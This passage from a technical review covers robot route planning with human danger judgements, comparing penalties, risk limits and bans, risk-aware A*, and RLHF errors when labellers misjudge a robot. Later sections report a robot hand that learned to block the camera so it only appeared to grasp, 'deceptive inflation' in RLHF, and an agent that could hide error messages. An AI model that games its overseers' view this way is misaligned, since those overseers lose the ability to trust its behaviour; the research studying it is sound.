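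Hidden rules define when an action is dangerous. Putting a knife on the table, for example, counts as dangerous if a child is near. A program checks each plan against these rules, so the result doesn't depend on another language model. The tasks draw on household planning problems, a database of social norms and US hospital injury records. A language model drafted the tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that passed the automatic checks.

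The main test used 1,044 of the harder tasks and 23 models, with the commercial ones accessed in November 2025. These five produced valid plans most often:

| Model | Valid plans | Share of valid plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking version | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
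| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview almost always found a way to reach the goal, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a plan avoided the danger whether or not the robot could have carried it out, which they call safety intention. Across 18 open models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but safety intention only from 38% to 57%. The share of tasks that a model completes safely is roughly

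valid plans × safety intention

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gives 0.93 × 0.503, or 47%, close to the measured 45%. Larger open models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

With CoRS, A\* returns a valid route whenever one exists, but the model still has to recognise the danger, and that ability improved much less with model size. The DESPITE figures don't transfer directly to routes, however, because the tasks concern sequences of actions and the researchers chose the harder ones. In CoRS, the model is also prompted explicitly about each region, while in DESPITE it has to notice the danger without being prompted.

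DESPITE was easier than a real building in that its descriptions were complete and contained little irrelevant information. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the average share completed safely fell by 18.6 percentage points.

### Whose judgement of danger?

Someone who works in a building may know that the gate at the top of the back stairs stays open during deliveries, or that people hurry around a certain corner when shifts change. A camera image may not show these facts, and no general text contains them. The worker could include them in the instruction, but then the worker would be identifying the danger, and the model would only have to match the words to the right place.

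CoRS is cautious when information is missing, because avoiding a region marked "none" ranks above route length. This doesn't help if a description sounds complete but leaves out the danger. If the floor beside the stairs is described as clean, dry and empty, the model would probably output "cross".

Little evidence exists on whether models and people judge the same places to be dangerous. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, hand-labelled 1,243 images from a robot's camera with one of four danger levels, based on how close people were. Three small open models chose the right level for 28% to 30% of the images, where guessing would give 25%. Two recognised fewer than 3% of the high-danger scenes. With extra training and a detailed prompt, the third recognised 79% but also raised many false alarms.

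A correct label did not mean that the model had located the person. The position it marked overlapped with the person's true position about as much in correctly labelled images as in incorrectly labelled ones. On a costmap, a correct danger score placed in the wrong cells would leave the dangerous place without a penalty. These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and Rudas and Kuzmenko leave a comparison with larger ones to future work.

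Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) tested larger models in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*. Seventeen people ranked videos of possible paths for a cup, with five videos set among shelves and five in a kitchen. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, each in a fast and a "thinking" version, picked the most and least risky path in each scene. Among the shelves, where one path led to a laptop, the models agreed with the participants on the riskiest path in only 2 of 14 attempts, no better than guessing. In the kitchen, they agreed in 9 of 12. The models were given only the first and last frame of each video, while the participants watched all of it. Carrying a cup is also a different task from choosing a route.

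The researchers' own system uses a language model's danger rating only as a starting point and corrects it with videos of a person handling objects safely:

safety at distance d = (model's probability that the pair of objects is safe) × (share of the safe handling closer than d)

If the model gives a cup and a laptop a probability of 0.4, and the person held the cup within 30 cm of the laptop 10% of the time, the safety value at 30 cm is 0.04. This system agreed with the participants on all four choices, with one attempt at each. In a separate test with a robot arm, 14 people gave the system's paths the top rating for safety 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 times for paths a person steered by remote control.

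## Penalty, risk limit or forbidden zone

A drawn zone, a series of route choices and a language model's score can all lead to the same conclusion, for example that the 3 m of corridor beside an open staircase are dangerous. Engineers then have to decide how the planner uses that conclusion. The planner can add a fixed amount to a route's cost for every dangerous metre (a finite penalty), reject routes with too much total risk (a risk limit), or never enter the strip (a hard constraint).

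In the staircase example, the direct route is 10 m long. The table compares a penalty weight λ of 2, a limit of 2 m of exposure per trip, and a ban on the strip.

| Alternatives to the direct route | λ = 2 | At most 2 m of exposure | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 14 m detour | detour | detour | detour |
| A 17 m detour | past the stairs | detour | detour |
| A 17 m detour, or a 12 m route with 1 m of exposure | 12 m route | 12 m route | 17 m detour |
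| None | past the stairs | no route | no route |

### How a long detour overrides a penalty

At λ = 2, the robot will detour up to 6 m to avoid the 3 m beside the stairs. At λ = 100, it will detour up to 300 m, which is enough to avoid them in most buildings but perhaps not on a campus.

Engineers could set λ so high that no detour on the map outweighs it. The penalty would then work like a ban whenever a safe route exists. If none exists, the planner would still return the route with the least exposure.

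Near the break-even point, where both routes have the same planning cost, a small change in λ switches the robot to the other route. At λ = 1.3 the robot passes the stairs, and at λ = 1.4 it takes the 14 m detour.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework Based on Semantic Segmentation and Flipper Motions*, give a measured example. Their robot has tracks and movable flippers, so it can climb over obstacles or go around them. The planner uses

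cost of a step = (1 + j × ω) × length

where ω is the difficulty of the climb, from 0 on level ground to 1 on a vertical face, and j plays the role of λ. In one test, a platform 22 cm high stood in a hallway with enough room to pass beside it. With j = 1, the planner went around the platform. With j = 0.5, it went over.

The route over the platform took 31.4 s on average and tilted the robot by up to 31°, while the route around it took 25.1 s without any tilt. Halving the weight therefore made the trip rougher and 25% slower, because the cost function includes distance and climbing difficulty but not time. The planner switches routes at some weight between these two settings, the only ones the researchers tried.

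The published formula for the difficulty also has a problem with descents:

ω = (sin α + μ cos α − μ) / (1 − μ)

where α is the slope and μ is the friction coefficient. Downhill, sin α is negative and so is ω. Taken literally, the discount for driving off the platform would cancel the charge for climbing it, and no value of j would make the robot go around. The software presumably treats descents differently, but anyone who copied the formula would be rewarding a robot for driving down a staircase.

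### What a sum leaves out

A penalty per cell instead of per metre makes the route depend on the grid's cell size. Suppose the planner adds 0.1 for each dangerous cell. With cells 10 cm wide, the 3 m beside the stairs contain 30 cells, so the direct route has a total cost of 13 and the robot takes it. With 5 cm cells, the same stretch contains 60 cells, the total rises to 16, and the robot takes the detour. The Waterloo group's first factory planner has the same weakness because it adds a penalty per graph edge.

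Applying the penalty per metre solves this problem, but long, mild exposure can still add the same cost as short, severe exposure. At λ = 2, 30 m at hazard 0.1 adds 6 to the cost, and so does 3 m at hazard 1. Equal penalties are reasonable if the hazard value is the chance of the same accident per metre, because the expected number of accidents is then equal. They are wrong if 0.1 means a milder kind of harm, such as a scrape against a wall, and 1 means a fall down the stairs.

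One remedy is to limit the risk at each point as well as adding it up. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, do this for a simulated ship entering the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway. At each point, a probabilistic model estimates how likely a collision or grounding is and how serious it would be. The researchers gave the five levels of severity the weights 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so one catastrophic outcome counts as much as four critical ones. The software combines these estimates into a risk index r between 0 and 1. With their settings,

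cost of a stretch = 0.1 × length + 90 × r × length + turn penalty

where r is the average along the stretch. The planner rejects any stretch on which r exceeds 0.15 at some point, even if its average is low. It also excludes water less than 6 m deep. The penalty is already steep below the limit, because a metre at r = 0.15 costs as much as 136 m of risk-free water.

The limit can only work where the planner checks it. The planner checks at most three points on each stretch, and a stretch can be up to 150 m long. The points can therefore be 50 m apart, more than the ship's length (36 m), and a narrow danger could lie between them. Similarly, an indoor planner that checked one point per metre could miss the top of a staircase.

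### Routes that no weight selects

Suppose a robot has three routes to its goal. Route A is 10 m long with a risk of 10, route B is 15 m with a risk of 6, and route C is 18 m with a risk of 1. No route is both longer and riskier than another, so each is a possible compromise between length and risk. Such routes are called Pareto-optimal.

| λ | A: 10 + 10λ | B: 15 + 6λ | C: 18 + λ | Planner's choice |
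|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 18 | 18.5 | A |
| 0.8 | 18 | 19.8 | 18.8 | A |
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 19 | C |
| 1.5 | 25 | 24 | 19.5 | C |

B costs less than A only if λ is above 1.25, and less than C only if λ is below 0.6. No λ meets both conditions, so the planner switches from A to C at λ = 8/9 and never chooses B. With a risk limit of 6, the planner chooses B, because A exceeds the limit and B is shorter than C. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls solutions like B "unsupported" and notes that weighted sums can miss them when the options are discrete, as routes on a grid are.

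Missing B does not always matter. Going from A to B adds 5 m and removes 4 units of risk, while going from B to C adds only 3 m and removes another 5 units. If every unit of risk is worth the same number of metres, anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer C to B. B makes sense for people who don't trade risk for distance at a fixed rate, perhaps because they consider a risk of 6 safe enough or because the robot's battery lasts only 16 m.

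The gap matters more when software learns from people's choices. Someone who prefers B to both A and C has answered consistently, but the answers imply that λ is both above 1.25 and below 0.6. The Waterloo group's 2018 algorithm would find no weight that fits both answers. The versions that allow for mistakes would treat at least one answer as an error.

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, propose replacing the sum with the larger of the two weighted terms:

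cost = max(length, w × risk)

With w = 2, route A costs 20, B costs 15 and C costs 18, so the planner chooses B. Any w between 1.5 and 3 gives the same result. With a suitable weight, this cost can select any Pareto-optimal route, though ties need a small extra term to resolve them.

Wilde and colleagues compared weighted-sum and weighted-maximum costs on a graph of 1,000 points, with path length and closeness to obstacles as the objectives. From 200 random sets of weights, the sum produced 11 distinct trade-offs and the maximum produced 40. They note that research on human feedback commonly uses weighted sums, citing the Waterloo user study as an example. They leave to future work the problem of learning the weights of a maximum from people.

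*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) adds zones of low, medium and high risk to a cluttered indoor map. Planning with the weighted maximum found 74 Pareto-optimal routes, while planning with the sum found 37. However, the maximum's routes covered only slightly more of the trade-off space (0.79, compared with 0.77), which suggests that many of the extra routes were close to ones the sum had found.

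The maximum is also harder to compute. On the largest map with risk zones, an exact search took 84.5 s on average. Kalavadia and colleagues cut this to 6.9 s by repeatedly removing part of a route and using A\* with a weighted sum to fill the gap. The resulting costs were 2.7% above the optimum on average.

### A\* with a risk limit

Ordinary A\* cannot enforce a limit on total risk, because it keeps only the lowest-cost route to each cell. Suppose the cost is distance, and the whole trip must have at least a 0.9 probability of no accident. One route reaches a doorway after 5 m with a 0.92 probability of no accident, and another reaches it after 7 m with a probability of 0.99. The robot has a 0.95 probability of completing the rest of the trip safely. The shorter route therefore has a total probability of 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874, which is too low, while the longer one has 0.94, which is enough.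 A\* would have discarded the longer route at the doorway and missed this solution.

Xiang, Xie and Chen (2024), in *Learning-accelerated A\* Search for Risk-aware Path Planning*, solve this by adding safety as a third dimension to the search, next to the two coordinates of the cell. Their planner is for drones over cities. Each cell has a risk between 0 and 1, and the search works as follows:

1. The start has a safety of 1, less any risk in the starting cell.
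2. At each step, the software multiplies the safety so far by (1 − risk) of the new cell. It rejects the step if the result falls below the limit.
3. If a new route to a cell is longer and less safe than one already on record, the software discards it. If it is shorter and safer, it replaces the old one. If it is longer but safer, the software keeps both.
4. The search always continues from the entry with the lowest f, the length so far plus the estimated length to come, and stops when it takes the goal from the list.

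If two routes reach the same cell and one is both longer and less safe, discarding it cannot lose the best solution. Any continuation from that cell adds the same length to both routes and multiplies both safety values by the same number.

The paper illustrates this with a two-by-two grid and a limit of 0.9. Two routes, each two steps long, lead from the bottom left to the top right. The route through the top left, where the risk is 0.1, has a safety of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 at the goal, so the planner rejects it. The route through the bottom right, where the risk is 0.05, has a safety of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and passes.

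The extra dimension can make the search much larger. If a route passes ten places where the robot can choose between a short, risky branch and a longer, safer one, the search may have to keep up to 1,024 combinations of length and safety. With 20 such places, it may have to keep over a million. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Xiang and colleagues measured this on grids of 256 cells. The search explored an average of 232 entries on random risk maps and 553 on maps of wind around tall buildings, so on the wind maps it must have visited some cells several times. A neural network trained to estimate the remaining cost reduced these averages to 167 and 265. The average time fell from 42 to 24 ms on the random maps and from 64 to 22 ms on the wind maps. The average route length stayed the same, but A\* is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest permitted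 route, because the training discourages overestimates without ruling them out. Training for these grids took 350 hours for the random maps and 250 for the wind maps, and a 100 m by 100 m floor with 5 cm cells would have more than 15,000 times as many cells.

### Turning survival into an ordinary cost

If only safety matters, the planner doesn't need the third dimension. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the software can give each step the cost

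cost of a step = −ln(1 − risk)

and look for the lowest total. In the small grid, a risk of 0.05 costs 0.051. Two such steps cost 0.103, which equals −ln 0.9025. The route with the lowest total is the one with the highest probability of survival. No step has a negative cost, so Dijkstra's algorithm works without changes.

| Risk of a step | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
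| 0.9 | 2.303 |
| 1 | infinite |

The cost is nearly equal to the risk when the risk is small, and it rules out any place where an accident is certain. *APULSE* (2025) uses this cost for an unmanned ground vehicle that must avoid enemy fire. *Learning to Assess Danger from Movies for Cooperative Escape Planning* (2022) applies it to danger estimates from a trained model.

A planner that minimises only this cost ignores length, so it would send the robot an extra kilometre to avoid a tiny risk. Minimising length plus λ times the cost takes both into account, and λ sets how far the robot will detour to avoid a given risk. At λ = 1,000, the robot will go about 10 m out of its way to avoid a 1% chance of an accident. But this is a weighted sum again, so it can miss routes like B. Finding the shortest route within a limit on the logarithmic cost needs the third dimension again, because the software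 must track length and risk separately.

### Why limits need accurate probabilities

Multiplying step by step assumes that the risks at different points are independent, but they rarely are. A robot that has drifted towards a staircase is still close to it 5 cm later, so the calculation counts the same near miss repeatedly. Adding the probabilities has a similar problem, because it assumes that no two accidents can happen on the same trip.

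*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) measured the error with simulated robots. In one two-dimensional setting, for routes with a true collision risk of about 1%, adding the risks of individual points gave an estimate of 23%, and multiplying the survival probabilities gave 20%. Using more points made the estimates worse. As the number of points grows, the sum increases without limit and the estimate from multiplication approaches 100%, so the planner eventually rejects every route.

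Their alternative simulates many complete runs and counts the collisions. The software then widens or narrows the obstacles and plans again, repeating until the route has the intended risk. This took roughly 5 to 10 seconds, not counting preparation. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) instead applies the limit to each position separately, and warns that other approximations can underestimate the risk and accept unsafe plans.

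Janson and colleagues note that the rough estimates may still rank routes correctly, which is enough for a planner that only compares them. If every estimate is 20 times too high, an engineer can make λ 20 times smaller and get the same routes as accurate estimates would give. With a risk limit of 5%, the engineer can't correct for the error without knowing its size.

Human feedback is hard to use with a risk limit because someone who marks a corridor as bad has not given the probability of an accident there. Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate their ship model with accident data, so its limit of 0.15 is a design setting, not a 15% chance of an accident. An engineer can avoid probabilities by limiting something measurable, such as the number of metres beside a marked edge, but someone still has to decide how many metres are acceptable.

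### The case against bans

Forbidding a zone requires no weight or probability, but it can leave the robot without a route. If the only corridor to the lift runs beside the stairs, forbidding its full width ends all deliveries to that side of the building. Sent and Overmars's proof that danger zones leave a route open doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the zones don't touch obstacles. Janson and colleagues warn that widening obstacles to meet an overcautious risk limit can also close every path to the goal.

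A route around a forbidden zone, if one remains, can be very long. A robot forbidden to cross a 3 m strip will drive 140 m around it, possibly past dangers that nobody has marked.

Mistakes also matter more with a ban. If someone marks 3 m of harmless floor as dangerous and λ is 2, a penalty adds at most 6 m to any trip, while a ban has no maximum. The tracked robot's planner combines both forms. It adds a penalty for areas that are hard to cross and rejects any that its image network labels impassable. The network's average accuracy was about 94%, and if it labels a passable gap as impassable, no value of j can make the planner use that gap.

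A ban that covers only the stairs can also send the robot along the top step, because the shortest permitted route follows the ban's boundary. The zone therefore needs a margin. Janson and colleagues point out that when steering errors follow a bell curve, a slightly wider margin makes crossing the edge much less likely. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm, a margin of 31 cm leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the edge at a given point, and 37 cm leaves 1 in 10,000. Skids on a loose surface don't follow this curve and could require a much wider margin.

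### Which form suits which hazard

None of these studies compared all three forms using the same human judgements, so the following matches are inferences from how the methods work.

| Hazard | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open staircase or other drop | Ban with a margin, plus a penalty that fades with distance | A fall is severe and the edge stays in place |
| Glass panel or table corner | Ban on contact, plus a small penalty nearby | A few centimetres of clearance remove most of the danger |
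| Blind corner | Penalty, with a lower speed | The robot often has to pass it, and the danger depends on who is coming |
| Rough or wet floor | Penalty | A short crossing may be better than a long detour |
| Several moderate risks on one trip | Risk limit | Each may be acceptable alone, but not all together |

If the only way to the goal passes the staircase, the ban should make the robot stop and ask for help. With a very large penalty, the robot would instead go past the staircase without asking.

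Most of the systems in the earlier sections use finite penalties, including the Waterloo planners, PACER and SPACER with their terrain costs, HALO's planner, AFS and the language-model planners that give each object a danger score. The virtual walls, the beware list and the obstacles that ERUPT's users draw are bans. Two systems fall between penalties and bans. *Hey Robot!* combines penalties with fixed collision constraints, and the top-ranked regions in CoRS work like bans unless every route crosses one.

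None of these route planners limits the total risk of a trip. To handle a trip that passes several moderate hazards, an engineer would have to add that limit and collect a new kind of feedback, such as how many metres beside a drop or how many blind corners people would accept on one delivery.

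## When the human judgement is wrong or incomplete

Penalties, risk limits and bans all depend on people to say which places are dangerous. AFS assumes that their answers are accurate, but even trained contractors made mistakes, which caused ReQueST's falls during training. Careful people can also be wrong, for example if they overestimate the robot's abilities or their screen doesn't show a drop.

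### What people believe about the robot

The floor beside an open staircase is more dangerous for a robot that skids than for one that brakes well, so people judging a route must also judge how well the robot can control its movement. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study how these judgements of the robot affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains software on people's choices between examples of its behaviour, in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

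They give the example of a car that can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer path far from it. Someone who trusts the car may prefer the short path. But if the trained car cannot follow that path exactly, or makes a mistake further along, it may go over the edge.

The same thing can happen in the staircase example. Suppose a fall is as bad as 1,000 m of extra driving. A person who thinks the robot would fall on one trip in 1,000 adds 1 m to the 10 m direct route and prefers it to the 14 m detour. If the robot actually falls on one trip in 100, the direct route has an expected cost of 20 m. The person's choice implies that λ is below 4/3, but the right value for this robot is 10/3.

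Dandekar and colleagues add the labeller's expectations to the logistic choice model by comparing the total advantages of the actions in each clip instead of the costs of two routes. The advantage of an action is the expected future reward if the robot takes it and then behaves as the labeller expects, minus the expected future reward if the robot behaves as expected from the start. An earlier model used the best possible behaviour in place of the expected behaviour, which in effect assumes that the labeller expects a perfect robot.

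In a small example from the paper, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a place where the robot either gains 10 or loses 10. If the probability of losing is p, the risky action has an expected value of 10 − 20p. A labeller who believes p is 0.2 values the risky action at 6 and prefers it. If p is really 0.7, the risky action's expected value is −4.

The researchers define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy training can achieve. They also prove a limit on the damage from a mistaken belief:

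expected total reward ≥ best achievable − δ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the error in the labeller's estimate for one action, and γ is the discount factor for each later step. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 could cost up to 100. This is the worst case, in which the robot keeps returning to the place the labeller misjudged. The proof also assumes that people answer without random errors and that the trained policy obeys every answer.

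To test the theory, Dandekar and colleagues used a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff cells that each subtracted 200 points. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the simulated labeller assumed a value for that share that could be wrong. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Random moves the labeller assumed | 0% actual | 10% actual | 30% actual | 50% actual |
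|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A labeller with a more accurate belief about the agent did not always teach it better. When half the agent's moves were random, a labeller who assumed the agent was flawless taught it to walk near the cliffs, and it often fell. The correct assumption gave a better result. But when only 10% of the moves were random, assuming a flawless agent worked better than the correct assumption.

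### How a crash video changed people's choices

Dandekar and colleagues then recruited 259 people online for a study with a simulated self-driving car. One group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair drove faster and had less room for error.

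The researchers analysed 138 participants, 46 per group, after removing people who failed attention and quality checks and equalising the groups. People who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had watched safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, a random person from the crash group would prefer more cautious driving than a random person from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

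The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on less certain answers is unknown. The researchers also didn't train a car on the answers, so the study shows that beliefs affect preferences but not that correcting those beliefs makes driving safer.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about known limitations, such as an unusually limited turning radius, and regularly showing them how the current version behaves. For a robot near stairs, engineers could tell people its braking distance and how far off its position estimate can be. They would also need to avoid counting the same risk twice. If people already allow for skidding when they judge a route, an extra safety margin for skidding could cause needless detours.

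### When the screen hides the drop

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged it from video clips, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

A route preview can also mislead people. Suppose someone compares two routes on a floor plan that shows an open stairwell as ordinary floor. The direct route is 10 m long, with 3 m beside the stairwell, and the detour is 14 m long. The person would accept 2 m of extra travel to avoid each metre beside a drop. If they knew about the stairwell, they would put the direct route's cost at 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 and choose the detour. But from the plan they think there is only a 10% chance of a drop, so they put the cost at 10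 + 0.1 × 6 = 10.6 and choose the direct route. They would choose the detour only if they thought the chance of a drop was more than two thirds.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that people form a belief about what happened from what they can see, then compare the expected rewards under that belief. Software that assumes people saw everything learns how good a behaviour looks to them, which may differ from how good it is.

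The researchers call the difference an overestimation error if the behaviour looks better than it is and an underestimation error if it looks worse. In the floor-plan example, the direct route's cost looks 5.4 m lower than it is, which is an overestimation error of 5.4 m.

Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF misses the best policy for this reason, the policy it learns has at least one of two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

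One fault is "deceptive inflation", in which people overestimate the robot's behaviour more than they would overestimate the best policy, so the behaviour looks better to them. This can happen without the robot intending it, because a planner that minimises the learned cost will favour routes whose dangers are missing from the plan.

The other fault is "overjustification", in which the robot does its real task worse in order to reduce people's underestimation. Suppose a harmless 10 m route passes behind a partition, and the viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that 3 m of it run beside open stairs. At λ = 2, the viewer would put the route's cost at 13. A robot trained on this person's choices would instead take a 12 m route in full view, adding 2 m to the trip only to look safe.

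### Correcting for what people could not see

If the software knew what people believed, it could interpret their answers more accurately, but some uncertainty could remain. In the floor-plan example, the software could learn from enough answers that the strip beside the hidden stairs adds 0.6 to the route's apparent cost. If people believe there is a 90% chance of ordinary floor and a 10% chance of a drop, the extra costs could be 0 for the floor and 6 for the drop, or 0.6 for both. More answers about the same picture would fit both possibilities, so the software would need answers about a different picture, such as one that shows the stairs, to tell them apart.

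Lang and colleagues tested the idea on two small software-installation tasks with a simulated person. In one task, the agent could hide error messages. Standard training missed the best policy in all four settings. Training that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attribute one success to luck. They also prove that, when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned rewards. When ambiguity remains, they suggest looking for methods that act conservatively.

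*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's belief as a set of features and how strongly the person thinks each is present, since nobody can realistically list a person's probability for every possible sequence of events. If someone is known to have believed that the robot hand had grasped the ball, the software can treat their praise as praise for grasping. Similarly, if someone approved the direct route believing it had no stairs, the software could treat this as approval of a corridor without stairs and leave the stairs' penalty unchanged. The work is theoretical. Lang and Forré consider exact models of belief unrealistic and make a preliminary proposal to build approximate ones from large pre-trained models.

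Another approach is to show people the likely consequences before they judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with chatbots that give shopping advice. During training, a language model simulated the outcome of each purchase, and the feedback took it into account. A study with 200 people compared the resulting chatbot with one trained on immediate feedback.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
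|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned whether the product met their needs. A route preview could likewise show people likely outcomes by simulating 100 trips with realistic steering errors and reporting how many end in a fall. This would help people who know about the stairs but misjudge how well the robot steers.

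Simulating trips would not help if the map leaves out the stairs, because every simulated trip would end safely. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes a chatbot's incentive to mislead people, as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells them. Their argument doesn't carry over to a missing staircase, because that error depends on the route. It makes only the routes past the stairs look safer than they are.

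### When to ask

People can also have the relevant information but not be asked for it at a useful moment. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 publications on robots that learn from human feedback and included 20 that tested real people and measured effects on both the people and the robot. Only one of the 20 measured perceived safety, and most of the experiments were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants.

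The researchers then ran their own experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates in a workshop while a humanoid robot delivered and collected them, crossing the paths of two other robots. On a form, participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group could open the form whenever they wanted, while the other saw it after every third crate the robot carried to the conveyor belt.

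Forty-eight people completed the experiment. The researchers excluded four who gave no feedback, which left 23 in the user-started group and 21 in the system-requested group. After the experiment, participants filled in questionnaires on perceived safety, workload and sense of control. The software also recorded the inverse of the time to collision, which rises as a collision gets closer, and kept the highest value from the five seconds before the form opened.

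| Measure | User-started | System-requested |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Share of positive answers | 78% | 93% |

The requests produced more answers without a credible increase in workload. But multiplying these averages suggests only about 0.6 negative answers per person, compared with about 1.2 in the user-started group. User-started answers also matched people's later ratings of perceived safety more closely, with a difference in the strength of this link of 1.0 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9).

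The evidence on physical danger was weaker. User-started answers seemed to better reflect the robot's closest approaches to the participant, but the credible interval for the difference (−0.01 to 0.35) included zero. There was no such difference for approaches to the other robots.

The form's timing and wording may explain some of the positive answers. Requests for feedback appeared just as the robot completed a task, which may have put people in a favourable mood. The robot also stopped automatically within 1 m of others, so people could consider the distance technically sufficient even if it felt too close. Coroiu and colleagues did not train a robot on the answers, so it is unknown which group's feedback would have produced better routes.

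The four excluded people show a weakness of relying on volunteered feedback. If a planner treats silence as approval, it will record as safe every dangerous place they noticed but didn't report. A planner could accept complaints at any time and also ask people about places with no complaints, preferably just after the robot passes each one.

People's judgements can also depend on what they are asked. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators compared two robot control policies on the same task and estimated how far each had succeeded. In 11% of comparisons, their preference did not match their own success estimates. Sometimes an evaluator gave both policies equal estimates but still preferred one, for example because it moved more decisively. Similarly, a person could prefer a route because the robot drove smoothly, even if it was not safer, so feedback questions should ask about danger explicitly.

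### When people disagree

People who have the same view and answer the same question may still want different amounts of clearance. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), 41 seated participants pressed a button to stop an approaching humanoid robot at the closest distance they still found comfortable. The robot was 1.18 m tall, moved at 0.4 m/s and held its arms in one of four positions.

Gao and colleagues estimated that the distance at which 80% of people would not yet have stopped the robot ranged from 0.88 m to 1.47 m, depending on the arm position. Fully extended arms increased the average stopping distance by 31 to 36 cm compared with lowered arms. A smaller room affected people's comfort and pupil responses but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot.

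Speed and timing also affect comfort. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 people rated their comfort as a robot passed them in a hallway 3.2 m wide. The standard deviation of their ratings was 17% to 28% at 1.4 m/s and 29% to 36% at 2.8 m/s. It stayed fairly stable across trials, which suggests consistent differences between individuals. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports that minimum distance is neither the only nor the strongest influence on comfort.

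In a corridor study with ten people, *Look Further* (2026) found that participants felt the robot was uncomfortably close when it moved aside at 6 m, while some found it confusing when it moved aside at 10 m. The researchers chose 8 m. At a blind corner, the robot may not detect a person until they are much closer than that.

Under a noise model, this kind of disagreement can look like carelessness. Suppose half the people in a building have a penalty weight λ of 0.5 and the other half have a λ of 3. With a 14 m detour around the stairs, the first half choose the direct route and the others choose the detour. If the model uses a single shared λ, the even split looks like a tie, which implies λ = 4/3. With a 17 m detour, people would split the same way, but the tie would now imply λ = 7/3. A single λ can fit both results only if the model treats people's answers as almost random, even though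 everyone answered consistently.

One remedy is to choose a value that satisfies a stated share of people, as Gao and colleagues do with their 80% boundary. In the example, satisfying the more cautious half would require λ = 3, and the others would get longer trips than they want. Gao and colleagues treat physical safety separately, as a hard constraint.

An 80% rule suits disagreements about comfort, but not ones where some people know more than others. If only one worker in ten knows that the gate above the back stairs stays open during deliveries, the rule could discard that worker's correct answer. The planner's designers would need to ask why people disagree before deciding whose answer to use.

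People also disagree about fairly simple judgements of quality. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 200 pairs of robot-arm videos in each of two settings, and all agreed on 78.5% and 80.0% of them. Three people would agree about this often if each independently gave the same "correct" answer 92% to 93% of the time. The agreement rates alone can't show whether the remaining answers were mistakes or real differences of opinion.

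### What to assume when evidence is scarce

Noise models work best when mistakes are random and independent. Several of the studies reviewed by Coroiu and colleagues use Bayesian models to account for noise. If nine people each make random, independent mistakes 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than once in 1,000 questions. But if all nine use a floor plan that doesn't show the stairs, they may all make the same mistake, and asking more people who use the same plan won't correct it.

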